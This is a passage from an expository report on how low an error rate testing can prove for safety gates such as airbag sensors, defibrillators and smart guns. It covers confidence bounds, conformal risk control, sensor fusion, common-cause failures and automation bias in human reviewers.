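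The fault took time to appear, but age wasn't the only cause. According to HotHardware's *Honda Recalls Nearly 100K Vehicles Over Dangerous Airbag Deployment Risk*, the supplier hadn't sufficiently checked the new material for this use. Tests of the original sensor couldn't have revealed the problem, so a manufacturer that changes a part needs to test the new version, including under conditions that simulate years of humidity.

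Honda had to expand the recall in 2026 because the supplier's data had missed some of the affected parts, so some owners had been driving with a suspect sensor for two years after the first recall. Auto123's *Honda issues new recall over seat sensor problem* reports that the expansion added 98,892 vehicles in the United States and 12,371 in Canada, and that Honda expected 1% of them to have the defect.

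Even owners included in the first recall might have had to wait. Honda (2024) told them in March 2024 that parts were scarce and that it would first repair cars whose airbag warning light was on. It expected more parts in January 2025. Prioritizing those cars was sensible, but it relied on each car detecting its own fault.

Other recalls involved cars that were almost new. In August 2026 Kia recalled 21,290 EV9 electric cars from the 2025 and 2026 model years because a faulty sensor might not switch off the passenger airbag (Williams, 2026, *Kia recalls more than 21,000 EV9 SUVs over child airbag injury risk*). Ford recalled more than 3,100 vehicles for the opposite problem. *Ford Bronco Sports and Mavericks Recalled For Airbag Failures* says that part of the seat sensor's bladder could break, switching the airbag off for adults as well as children. Ford knew of six breakages.

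None of these recalls gives an error rate. Reuters' *Honda recalls 750,000 US vehicles over air bag defect* (2024) reports 3,834 warranty claims and no injuries or deaths. The claims amount to about 0.5% of the recalled vehicles, but they include only faults that someone noticed. The lack of injuries is also weak evidence, because an injury requires a faulty sensor, a crash and a child or small adult in the front seat. If 1% of the 98,892 American cars added in 2026 have a faulty sensor, one car in 200 has a crash each year that triggers the airbags, and someone at risk is in the front seat in one of those crashes out of 20, there would be only about one dangerous deployment every four years. The one-in-200 and one-in-20 figures are invented.

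### What makes an error measurable

Defibrillators are easier to evaluate than airbag sensors because they store the signal they based each decision on. Experts can examine the ECG afterwards without time pressure, and engineers can run a new algorithm on the same recording. A car may record that the airbag was on, but usually nobody records whether a child was in the seat, so outside laboratory tests there is usually nothing to compare the sensor's decision with.

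Expert labels make it possible to count errors that nobody noticed at the time, including shocks that the device wrongly withheld. But the recordings that experts can label confidently may be easier to classify than the rest. The DEFI researchers excluded rhythms on which the physicians couldn't agree, and the Paris study of children left 390 of its 1,990 recordings out of the accuracy figures because of interference or pacemakers. The defibrillator still had to decide in the excluded cases, so a fair report should give their number and, where possible, the device's results on them.

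The algorithm also has to judge only whether a shock could stop the rhythm it detects. Under the Powerheart's instructions, the rescuer has to check that the patient is unresponsive, not breathing normally and without a pulse. A gun that had to judge its user's intent would have no signal equivalent to the heart rhythm to record, and experts might disagree about the right answer even after a trial.

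Measured error rates assume that nobody is tampering with the device, which may not hold for devices connected to a network. If someone altered a defibrillator's software, error rates measured on patients' hearts would not predict how often it made mistakes. When the FDA approved the Powerheart G5 in 2018, it barred the company from distributing the device until the company had carried out an approved plan to secure it and the servers it connects to.

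## How low an error rate can testing prove?

A sensor or classifier that makes no errors in a test may still make some in use. The number of trials limits how low an error rate the test can support, and showing that the most dangerous errors are rare enough often takes an impractical number of trials.

### No failures in n trials

Let p be a gate's true error rate. If every trial is independent and has the same chance of an error, the chance of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

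(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients and reported no deaths or complications. For a gate, 300 trials without an error support an error rate below about 1% (3/300) at 95% confidence. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

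FN's smart pistol, which made no recognition errors in 150 attempts, could therefore still fail up to about 2% of the time. FN wanted at most one failure in 2,000 attempts, and it would need about 6,000 attempts without an error to support that rate.

A 95% confidence bound means that if the true error rate were above the bound, the gate would have done this well less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. If 20 manufacturers each submitted a lock with a 1% error rate for a 300-trial test, we should expect about one lock to pass without an error.

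When the thing to be detected is rare, a very low false positive rate can be far worse than a rate of zero. *The First Positive* gives the example of a medical test that produced no false positives in 13,000 people, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the false positive rate really is zero, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If it is one in 13,000, only 4.9% of them do. The rule of three allows a rate as high as three in 13,000, in which case only about 1.7% would.

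### When some trials fail

If the gate makes k errors in n trials, the exact binomial bound is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would happen only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the one above. A computer can solve it for any other k. These are the bounds for 600 trials:

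| Errors in 600 trials | Observed rate | 95% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.79% |
| 2 | 0.33% | 1.05% |
| 6 | 1.00% | 1.96% |

If a pistol malfunctions six times in 600 rounds, the most that California allows, the test shows with 95% confidence only that its malfunction rate is below about 2%. A state that wanted the same confidence in a rate below 1% could allow at most one malfunction in 600 rounds.

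Defibrillator makers usually report this kind of bound as a minimum rate of correct decisions. ZOLL's operator's guide for the R Series defibrillator reports that the algorithm made no errors on 2,210 recordings of normal rhythm. At 90% confidence, the false permission rate is below 2.3/2,210, or 0.104%, so specificity is at least 99.896%, which rounds to 99.9%. Supporting 99.9% without rounding would have required 2,302 error-free recordings. The guide labels its limits as 90%, but they match a stricter 95% calculation. For normal rhythm, both calculations round to 99.9%.

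This is strong evidence that the algorithm met the 99% goal for normal rhythm. The same guide gives results for only 69 recordings of fine fibrillation. The algorithm recognised 89.9% of them, with a lower limit of 81.8%, so it could miss almost one in five cases of fine fibrillation.

To support a claim of at most one error in a million trials, the limit that the 1968 criteria set for nuclear weapons in accidents, a test needs about three million trials without an error. At 1,000 trials a day, that would take more than eight years. If one error occurred, the test would need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

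These bounds give only an upper limit on the error rate, and estimating the rate itself requires observing more errors. Under the "Rule of 30" in *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002), a tester must observe at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed rate. For example, 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials is an observed rate of 1%, so the tester can be 90% confident that the true rate is between 0.7% and 1.3%.

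### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing alone can't show the very low failure rates required of some software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in ten billion hours. The two NASA researchers calculated how long testers would have to wait for the first failure:

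| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testing still takes too long when engineers fix errors as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.08% over six rounds. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Later bugs take longer to find because the ones that cause frequent failures tend to show up first.

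Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. Their flight software handles at least ten inputs a second, so a low failure rate per hour requires an extremely low rate per input. A system that receives one input a month can meet the same hourly rate with a much higher failure rate per input. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect the first failure in 16 days. Many gates also make decisions rarely. At that speed, a computer could run three million recorded fingerprints through a lock's software in about three and a half days.

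But someone has to collect three million fingerprints that represent real use, and know the right answer for each. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their 1993 paper and said that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. They said the main doubts were now about other things, such as whether the test equipment was trustworthy.

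### What prior evidence can add

Engineers rarely know nothing about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which combines an earlier belief with new evidence. For someone who starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

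t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Earlier evidence can increase these chances. In the simplest version of their formula, it counts as b extra hours of testing without a failure:

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

To have an even chance of a million more hours without a failure after testing for only 1,000, the engineer needs b to be 999,000. Almost all of the confidence then comes from what the engineer believed before the test.

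A good record with similar products is one source of such belief, but it usually supports only modest claims. If all n products made with a company's method have been reliable enough, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will be too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has about an 8% chance of falling short. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

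Mathematical proofs can rule out some design errors, such as a gun lock's program permitting a shot without a fingerprint match, though proofs can contain mistakes. A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, so it can't show that a fingerprint sensor will recognise a wet finger.

Some statisticians think that prior evidence deserves more weight when there have been no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a cautious upper bound can mislead when someone uses it as an estimate in a later calculation. For the FN pistol, which had no failures in 150 attempts, the bound is about 2%. If all error rates were considered equally likely before the test, the expected error rate after it would be 1 in 152, or about 0.7%. A police department that used the bound as its estimate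 would expect three times as many refusals as that. The bound is still useful as a warning of how high the error rate could be, particularly when the prior evidence comes from the manufacturer.

### What the design can add

A simple, separate safety device can support a lower error rate than testing alone. Littlewood and a colleague, Rushby, analysed systems in which two channels must both fail before an accident happens. One channel is complex, and the other is simple enough that it may contain no design errors at all. If p_A is the complex channel's failure rate and q_B is the probability that the simple one contains any error, then

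probability of an accident on each demand ≤ p_A × q_B

For example, 30,000 demands without a failure support a p_A of one in 10,000. If experts put the chance of any flaw in the simple channel at one in 100, the limit for the whole system is one in a million. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* calls the result pure arithmetic that any engineer can do.

Multiplying two failure rates would be riskier, because two imperfect channels may fail on the same difficult input, whereas a perfect channel never fails. The calculation still requires the experts' doubts about the two channels to be separate, and the one-in-100 figure is a judgement that no test has confirmed. The method also suits only some gates. A simple circuit that blocks firing while a switch is open might be free of design errors, but nobody could reasonably claim that of a face recogniser.

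Another option is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such a reliable gate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that safety engineers should never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide any further reduction in risk. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were discouraged to find requirements becoming stricter instead. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had a limit of one failure in a billion demands, 100 times stricter than the limit for an earlier plant, Sizewell B.

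Their 1993 paper is sometimes cited as showing that nobody can prove a rate lower than one in 10,000 or 100,000, but they rejected this reading. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and it may be much lower for a few lines of code than for an air traffic control network.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The binomial bound assumes that the tester fixed the gate's threshold before the test. Designers often want to use the same data to choose the threshold, which makes a misleadingly low error rate more likely unless they correct for it.

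Selective classification does this for a gate that can return "unsure". It limits the share of wrong answers among the cases that the gate decides. A version that uses binomial bounds has these steps:

1. Train the classifier and stop changing it.
2. Set aside a calibration set of labelled cases that the classifier has not seen, drawn from the conditions in which the gate will work.
3. List the candidate thresholds before looking at those cases.
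4. For each threshold, count the cases the gate would decide and the errors among them, then calculate the bound.
5. Keep the threshold that decides the most cases with a bound below the target. If there is none, don't certify the gate.

With ten candidate thresholds, allowing each a 0.5% chance of a misleading result keeps the total chance at 5% or less. The upper bound on the error rate after n decided cases without an error then rises from 3/n, the rule of three, to 5.3/n, so a bound of 1% requires about 530 such cases instead of 300. The share of wrong answers also depends on the base rate of illegitimate requests, because a gate that receives more of them will usually permit more of them by mistake.

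Conformal risk control gives a different guarantee. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) credits the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues and states its guarantee: the expected loss on a new case is at most a chosen level α. For a smart gun, the loss could be 1 if a stranger unlocks it and 0 if not. With a calibration set of n strangers, the designer chooses the most lenient threshold that satisfies

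(number of strangers who unlock the gun + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 strangers and α at 1%, up to nine of them may unlock the gun. If a new stranger from the same population is added and all 1,000 are ranked by score, the new stranger is equally likely to have any rank. They can unlock the gun only if they rank in the top ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

This argument holds even if the scores aren't real probabilities and the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier will need such a strict threshold that it also refuses many owners. The method needs the loss to move in one direction as the threshold gets stricter. The share of strangers who get in meets this condition because it can only fall, but the share of permissions that are wrong can rise if the stricter threshold mostly excludes owners. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) extends the guarantee to some losses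 that don't move in one direction.

### An average over similar cases

The 1% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new strangers, so a particular calibrated gun may have a higher false permission rate. If exactly nine of the 999 strangers unlock it, there is about a 46% chance that its true rate is above 1%. A designer who wants 95% confidence that this gun meets the limit can allow at most four of them to unlock it.

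Neither guarantee applies to any particular person. A stranger whose fingerprint resembles the owner's may unlock the gun nearly every time, while most other strangers never do.

Even when testing supports a low error rate for the whole population, the rate can also be very high in a subgroup. If one draw in 50 is with a wet hand, a lock that refuses half of those draws and no others has a refusal rate of only 1%. The rare failed truck parts in the study by Singh and colleagues were a real example of such a subgroup. A designer can calibrate each known group separately, but each group then needs its own sample. Supporting a 1% bound for each of ten groups takes about 3,000 trials in total without an error, and more for 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once.

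### When conditions change

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. One way to relax this assumption is to limit how much the distribution can change. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for software that decides when to stop searching for a better solution. If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most ρ, the guaranteed error rate rises by at most ρ. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

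The same reasoning applies to a gate. If 2% of real uses are of a kind that never appeared in the tests, and the rest are unchanged, then ρ is 2%. A guaranteed error rate of 1% becomes 3%, because the gate might fail in all the new cases. A guarantee of one in a million becomes about 2%, almost all of it from the new cases. The designer can't get the value of ρ from the theorem.

If the designer knows how the conditions will differ, they can weight each calibration case by how common it is in use divided by how common it was in the test. If wet hands made up 1% of tests but 20% of uses, each wet-hand test counts 20 times. With 1,000 tests, a fifth of the estimate then depends on only ten trials. Even if all ten succeeded, the refusal rate for wet hands could plausibly be as high as about 26%, which would add about 5 percentage points to the overall rate. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone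 Losses* (2026) also notes that large weights may require larger calibration samples.

Weighting test results to account for a change in inputs usually assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not. An increase in wet fingers at a fingerprint reader could fit this assumption, but a new sensor that produces a different image of the same finger may not.

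The weights can also be wrong. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a guarantee that stays valid as more calibration data arrives, but under shift it assumes the weights are given. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* leaves errors from estimating the weights to future work. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) claims no robustness to shift and reports results on a changed set of images only as a stress test.

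Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Certify or Refuse* how much harder the problem becomes when the weights are unknown. They ask when a method can certify that a system will decide at least a fraction β of new cases and get at most a fraction α of those decisions wrong. The method has labelled cases from the old conditions but only unlabelled ones from the new, and it either certifies a threshold or declines to.

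If only an upper limit on the weights is known, testing may be unable to show that a system meets even a very lax target. One such target is to decide half of the cases with up to half of the answers wrong. Liu and colleagues prove that no valid method can reliably certify every system that comfortably meets this target, however much data the method has. Their practical method therefore also assumes that the inputs fall into groups chosen in advance and that every input in a group has the same weight.

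They tested the methods in 1,024 simulated settings:

| Method | Result in 1,024 settings |
|---|---|
| Exact weights supplied | Certified 583, with no violations |
| Weights estimated by group | Certified 8, with no violations |
| Three methods without the joint guarantee | Broke the limits too often in 40, 108 and 662 settings |

The 583 settings show that certification was often possible with perfect knowledge of the shift, but having to estimate the weights removed almost all of that benefit. The simulated settings are not a sample of real gates, so they don't show how often a manufacturer would succeed. On real data, the method calibrated a question-answering system on one collection of questions, SQuAD, but did not certify it on another, NewsQA.

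More data helps slowly when a target is close to the limit of what the system can do. In the simulations, halving the margin between the target and that limit required about four times as many labelled cases.

A gate can also change the conditions it works in. *Conformal Policy Control* describes this effect in systems that choose actions, where acting on calibrated decisions changes the data the system later receives. At a school, students who learn that laptops set off the scanner may start carrying them differently, so a calibration set from the first week may not represent the second month.

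### Why real bounds are looser than they look

Test reports often count trials that are not independent. Mansfield and Wayman warn that ten attempts by each of 100 people give less certainty than one attempt by each of 1,000. If a lock either always works for someone or never does, 1,000 successful attempts by 100 people show only that the failure rate is below 3%, not below 0.3%. A common correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per person and r is the correlation between them. With ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 attempts count as about 182, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.6%.

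The same problem affects tests of many rounds on a few guns. The police specification's 60,000 rounds come from only six pistols. If a manufacturing fault affected only some pistols, testing six pistols without it would show only that fewer than about 39% of all pistols have it.

More trials eventually stop helping if the volunteers or conditions are unrepresentative. Mansfield and Wayman note that people with unusual features or physical disabilities may be missing from a group of volunteers. Testing the volunteers more often doesn't show how the lock will work for the people who are missing.

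Tuning a gate repeatedly on the same test set can also give a misleadingly good result. A lock that fails 2% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 150 trials without an error. If engineers try 20 versions with that failure rate, and their errors are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Reporting only the best version would make its failure rate look lower than 2%. Testing the chosen version on new cases avoids the problem. For tests in realistic conditions, Mansfield and Wayman advise making all adjustments to the device, including to its threshold, before collecting data.

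Wrong labels limit how low an error rate a test can measure. Volunteers sometimes present the wrong finger or get the wrong PIN, and Mansfield and Wayman warn that such mistakes can easily be more common than the device's own errors. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a test of three million cases contains about 3,000 wrong labels, while a gate that meets a one-in-a-million target should make about three errors. Reviewing every disagreement between the gate and the labels would find many of the wrong labels, but not those where the gate made the same mistake, for example if an algorithm and an expert both mistook fine fibrillation for a flat line.

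Field records also miss some failures. If people report only a fraction r of failures, n uses without a reported failure support a bound of about 3/(n × r). If every failure is reported, 10,000 uses without one support a bound of 0.03%. If owners report only one refusal in ten, the bound is 0.3%. For weapons that pass through a school scanner unnoticed, r is usually unknown, so there is no way to calculate the bound.

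### Why the bound doesn't cover an attacker

A confidence bound on the error rate applies only when inputs arrive as they did in the test, but an attacker looks for inputs that cause errors. If one input in ten million wrongly unlocks a gun, three million random trials have about a 74% chance of missing it, and an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Ordinary tests of fingerprint locks don't include this kind of search. Mansfield and Wayman define an impostor attempt as "zero-effort", meaning that a stranger presents their own finger as if it were the owner's. Their guidance doesn't cover the methods and skill of active impostors. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, has separate criteria for ordinary errors and for attacks with fakes in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019).

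Testing with fakes can also bound the error rate, but only for attacks like those in the test. If a fingerprint lock rejects silicone copies of 300 different fingers, its error rate for copies made the same way is below about 1%. That bound doesn't apply to a thief who uses another material or a better mould, even if the lock is tested with more copies of the same kind.

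## What should the system do when it is unsure or fails?

When a gate's sensor fails, the gate still has to permit or block the action, so its designer has to choose a default in advance. A gate that can return "unsure" also needs a default, because there may be nobody available to make the decision.

### Blocking or permitting by default

If a smart gun stays locked when its sensor fails, a thief can't fire it, but neither can an owner under attack. If it unlocks, the owner can fire it, but so can anyone who knows how to disable the sensor. A passenger airbag has the same problem, because the seat may hold a child or an adult.

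Shutting down a nuclear reactor is usually safe, so the choice is easier than for a gun in a break-in, which has no equivalent safe state. In one design, the reactor shuts down if two of four sensors signal a shutdown. When one sensor is faulty, the rule becomes two of the other three, and when two are faulty, either of the remaining sensors can shut the reactor down. If three fail, it shuts down automatically.

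The rule for choosing a threshold also gives the better default when the sensor fails, as long as p is the probability that the action is legitimate given the failure. Suppose that owners make 990 of every 1,000 attempts to fire a gun and thieves make 10, and that the sensor fails at random in 1% of attempts. About 99% of the failures happen to owners. If a false permission is ten times as bad as a false refusal, the gun should unlock, because p is above the required 91%. But if every thief can disable the sensor, thieves and owners each account for about 10 failures, so p drops to about 50% and the gun should stay locked.

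Allowing an action by default when the system fails makes sense only while few attackers can cause the failure. The police pistol specification requires that the gun still be able to fire if it detects jamming. This rule makes sense only while suspects rarely carry jammers.

A gate can also have different defaults at different times. For example, a gun could stay unlocked if its sensor fails after recognising the owner, and lock once the owner lets go. That would reduce false refusals during a fight without helping a thief who finds the gun later, though the gun would need a reliable way to detect that the owner has let go.

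### Combining sensors

Adding sensors makes it less likely that the gate has to rely on its default. Suppose each sensor refuses 2% of legitimate requests and permits 1% of illegitimate ones, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule | False refusals | False permissions |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2% | 1% |
| Both of two must permit | 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4% | 0.01² = 0.01% |
| Either of two can permit | 0.02² = 0.04% | 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2% |
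| Two of three must permit | 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12% | 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03% |

Requiring both sensors to approve an action makes false permissions 100 times rarer but nearly doubles false refusals. Allowing the action when either sensor approves has the opposite effect. Only the two-of-three rule reduces both errors, because one sensor can be wrong in either direction without changing the result.

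A second sensor can do more harm than good if it is much worse than the first. In *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, Daugman considers a strong test that is wrong once in 1,000 times and a weak one that is wrong once in 100. Over 100,000 genuine users and 100,000 impostors, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. Requiring people to pass both tests produces 1,100 errors, of which 1,099 are false refusals. But it also cuts false permissions from 100 to one, which is worthwhile if a false permission is more than about ten times as bad as a false refusal. Daugman proposes making the weak test more lenient, so that it adds fewer false refusals.

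Combining scores usually works better than combining yes-or-no answers, because a very good match on one sensor can make up for a mediocre match on another. In NIST tests, adding a face score to a fingerprint score cut false refusals by 64–85% while the false permission rate stayed at one in 10,000.

### When sensors fail together

All these gains depend on the sensors making their errors at different times. Suppose a gate uses three cameras, each with a 2% false refusal rate, and 1.5 percentage points of that come from darkness, which makes all three fail together. The two-of-three rule removes almost all the other false refusals but none of those caused by darkness, so the gate still refuses about 1.5% of legitimate requests, rather than the 0.12% it would refuse if the cameras' errors were independent.

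A shared data feed can do the same for false permissions. If two sensors use the same map, and map errors cause half of each sensor's false permissions, requiring both to approve still lets through about 0.5% of illegitimate requests, which is 50 times the 0.01% in the table.

Engineers call these common-cause failures. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has concluded from operating experience that they are a significant reason safety systems are unavailable.

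Classifiers can share errors even when different companies build them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less often than the best single model (90.5%). When several models were wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong answer.

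When errors are positively correlated, two steps fail together more often, but the chance that at least one fails is slightly lower. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives the example of two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.25% of cases and at least one would fail in 9.75%. With the measured correlation, these figures become 1.67% and 8.3%. For a gate that permits an action only when two sensors agree that it is safe, a similar correlation would greatly increase false permissions and slightly reduce false refusals.

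### Two frozen sensors outvote a working one

The Airbus A321 has three sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the wings. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall, so the flight computers block the pilots from raising the nose too far. On 5 November 2014, an A321 with 109 people on board was climbing after take-off from Bilbao, Spain, when two of the sensors froze in place at a reading of about 4.5°. The German accident investigator's report (BFU, 2015) describes what followed.

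The maximum angle falls as the aircraft speeds up. By the time the crew switched off the autopilot, the angle that triggers the protection had dropped to 4.2°, so the computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, even though the co-pilot was pulling back on the stick. About a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working, because it disagreed with the other two. The captain regained control by pulling back as far as he could, and the aircraft landed safely.

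This was a false refusal, because the protection blocked a safe command to raise the nose. The same kind of fault had caused a false permission six years earlier. Water had entered two of the three sensors on an A320 while workers prepared it for repainting, and the water froze in flight. According to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, this disabled the protection. The crew didn't know, and they lost control while testing how the aircraft handled at low speed. Flight Safety Foundation reports that all seven people on board died.

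More sensors of the same type might not have helped. In 2012 EASA described an A330 on which every angle-of-attack sensor froze during a climb. After the A321 incident, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) ordered airlines to replace the two main sensors on such aircraft with another manufacturer's model, which seemed to cope better with bad weather. The old model could remain as the standby. Using two models makes it less likely that all three sensors freeze together, but the two main sensors are still identical and can outvote the third.

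### Asking a person to confirm

Requiring a person to approve each permission works like requiring two sensors to agree. It reduces false permissions, but the person will also reject some legitimate actions or approve them too late. If the machine wrongly permits 1% of illegitimate actions and an independent reviewer would miss 5% of those, 0.05% of illegitimate actions get through. But if the reviewer defers to the machine in half of the cases they would otherwise have caught, about 0.5% get through, ten times as many.

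Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

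The experiment tested for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Training may explain the gap, but the experiment didn't test this. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the advice was correct in only about half of the trials. It probably includes many cases where participants kept their first answer because the AI agreed with it.

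People did much worse when they couldn't check the evidence. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 135 people saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had carried before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely better than guessing. The researchers didn't design the task to resemble real military targeting, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to drone crews.

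Experts can also be misled by wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI advice to judge whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting 29 errors but making 38 new ones. Time pressure didn't make them follow bad advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. The bias was generally weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs.

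### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to see the evidence as well as the machine's conclusion. They also need to know which sensors are working; Gettysburg's crew did not. In the aircraft and missile experiments, participants answered before they saw the advice, and many still changed their answers. A gate could instead keep the reviewer's first answer and send any disagreement with the machine to someone else. This would keep the check independent but take longer.

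Rejecting the machine's answer should also be as easy as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort.

The time a reviewer needs depends on how much they know about the situation. Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots then made inappropriate control inputs. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the investigators' finding that the crew tried and failed to understand the situation in the minute after the disconnection. A direct display of the angle of attack might have helped them, but the cockpit didn't have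 one.

Returning control to a person when the sensors fail is safe only if that person can take over in time. Someone who has relied on the machine may also have learned to make the same mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it.

### When people ignore a correct alarm

People can also trust a machine too little. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest sign of trouble, and that the resulting false alarms can make operators respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all.

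How much this happens varies between studies. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watched road scenes and listened for warnings. In an experiment that included false alarms, they ignored even fairly reliable warnings. Some earlier studies found that people responded more when warnings were more reliable, while others found little difference.

A more sensitive alarm can protect fewer people if staff act on fewer of its alerts. If an alarm detects 99% of weapons but staff act on only 70% of its alerts, they respond to about 69% of weapons. If a less sensitive alarm detects 95% and staff act on 95% of its alerts, they respond to about 90%. These numbers are invented, but a school could measure the real ones through unannounced drills with dummy weapons, provided the drills couldn't summon armed police.

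### Letting a person override the gate

An override reduces false refusals but also lets people permit actions the gate correctly blocked. The A321's crew eventually stopped the false stall protection by switching off one of the units that processed the sensor data, which also left them without protection against a real stall.

An override is much more useful if people know about it before they need it. Finding this one took almost an hour. The crew's handbook had no procedure for the problem. After looking at the readings from all three sensors, technicians on the ground suggested that two might have frozen. In December 2014 EASA required airlines to add an emergency procedure to the flight manual.

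Pilots are authorized to use an override, but a gun can't verify that the person pressing its override button is the owner. A secret code, like the one for Lodestar's PIN pad, would keep out most thieves but would be slower to use. If a gate has one override to permit an action and another to block it, designers also have to decide which takes precedence when two people disagree. At Kenwood, the reviewers' cancellation didn't stop the principal from calling the police.

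### Recognising an unfamiliar input

A classifier may give a definite answer to an input unlike anything in its training data. For example, if an ECG window resembles none of those stored in Ayala and colleagues' shock algorithm, only the constant b is left in the score:

f(x) ≈ b

The algorithm would advise a shock for any sufficiently strange signal if b is positive, and advise against one if b is negative. The constant b would therefore set a default that nobody deliberately chose.

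A designer can add a check that measures how similar the new window is to its closest match:

return "unsure" if the largest value of exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) is below c

Raising the cut-off c catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more ordinary ones. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the check flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Then only about 8% of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar. Blocking every flagged input reduces false permissions but adds false refusals for about 1% of ordinary legitimate requests. Permitting them all has the opposite effect.

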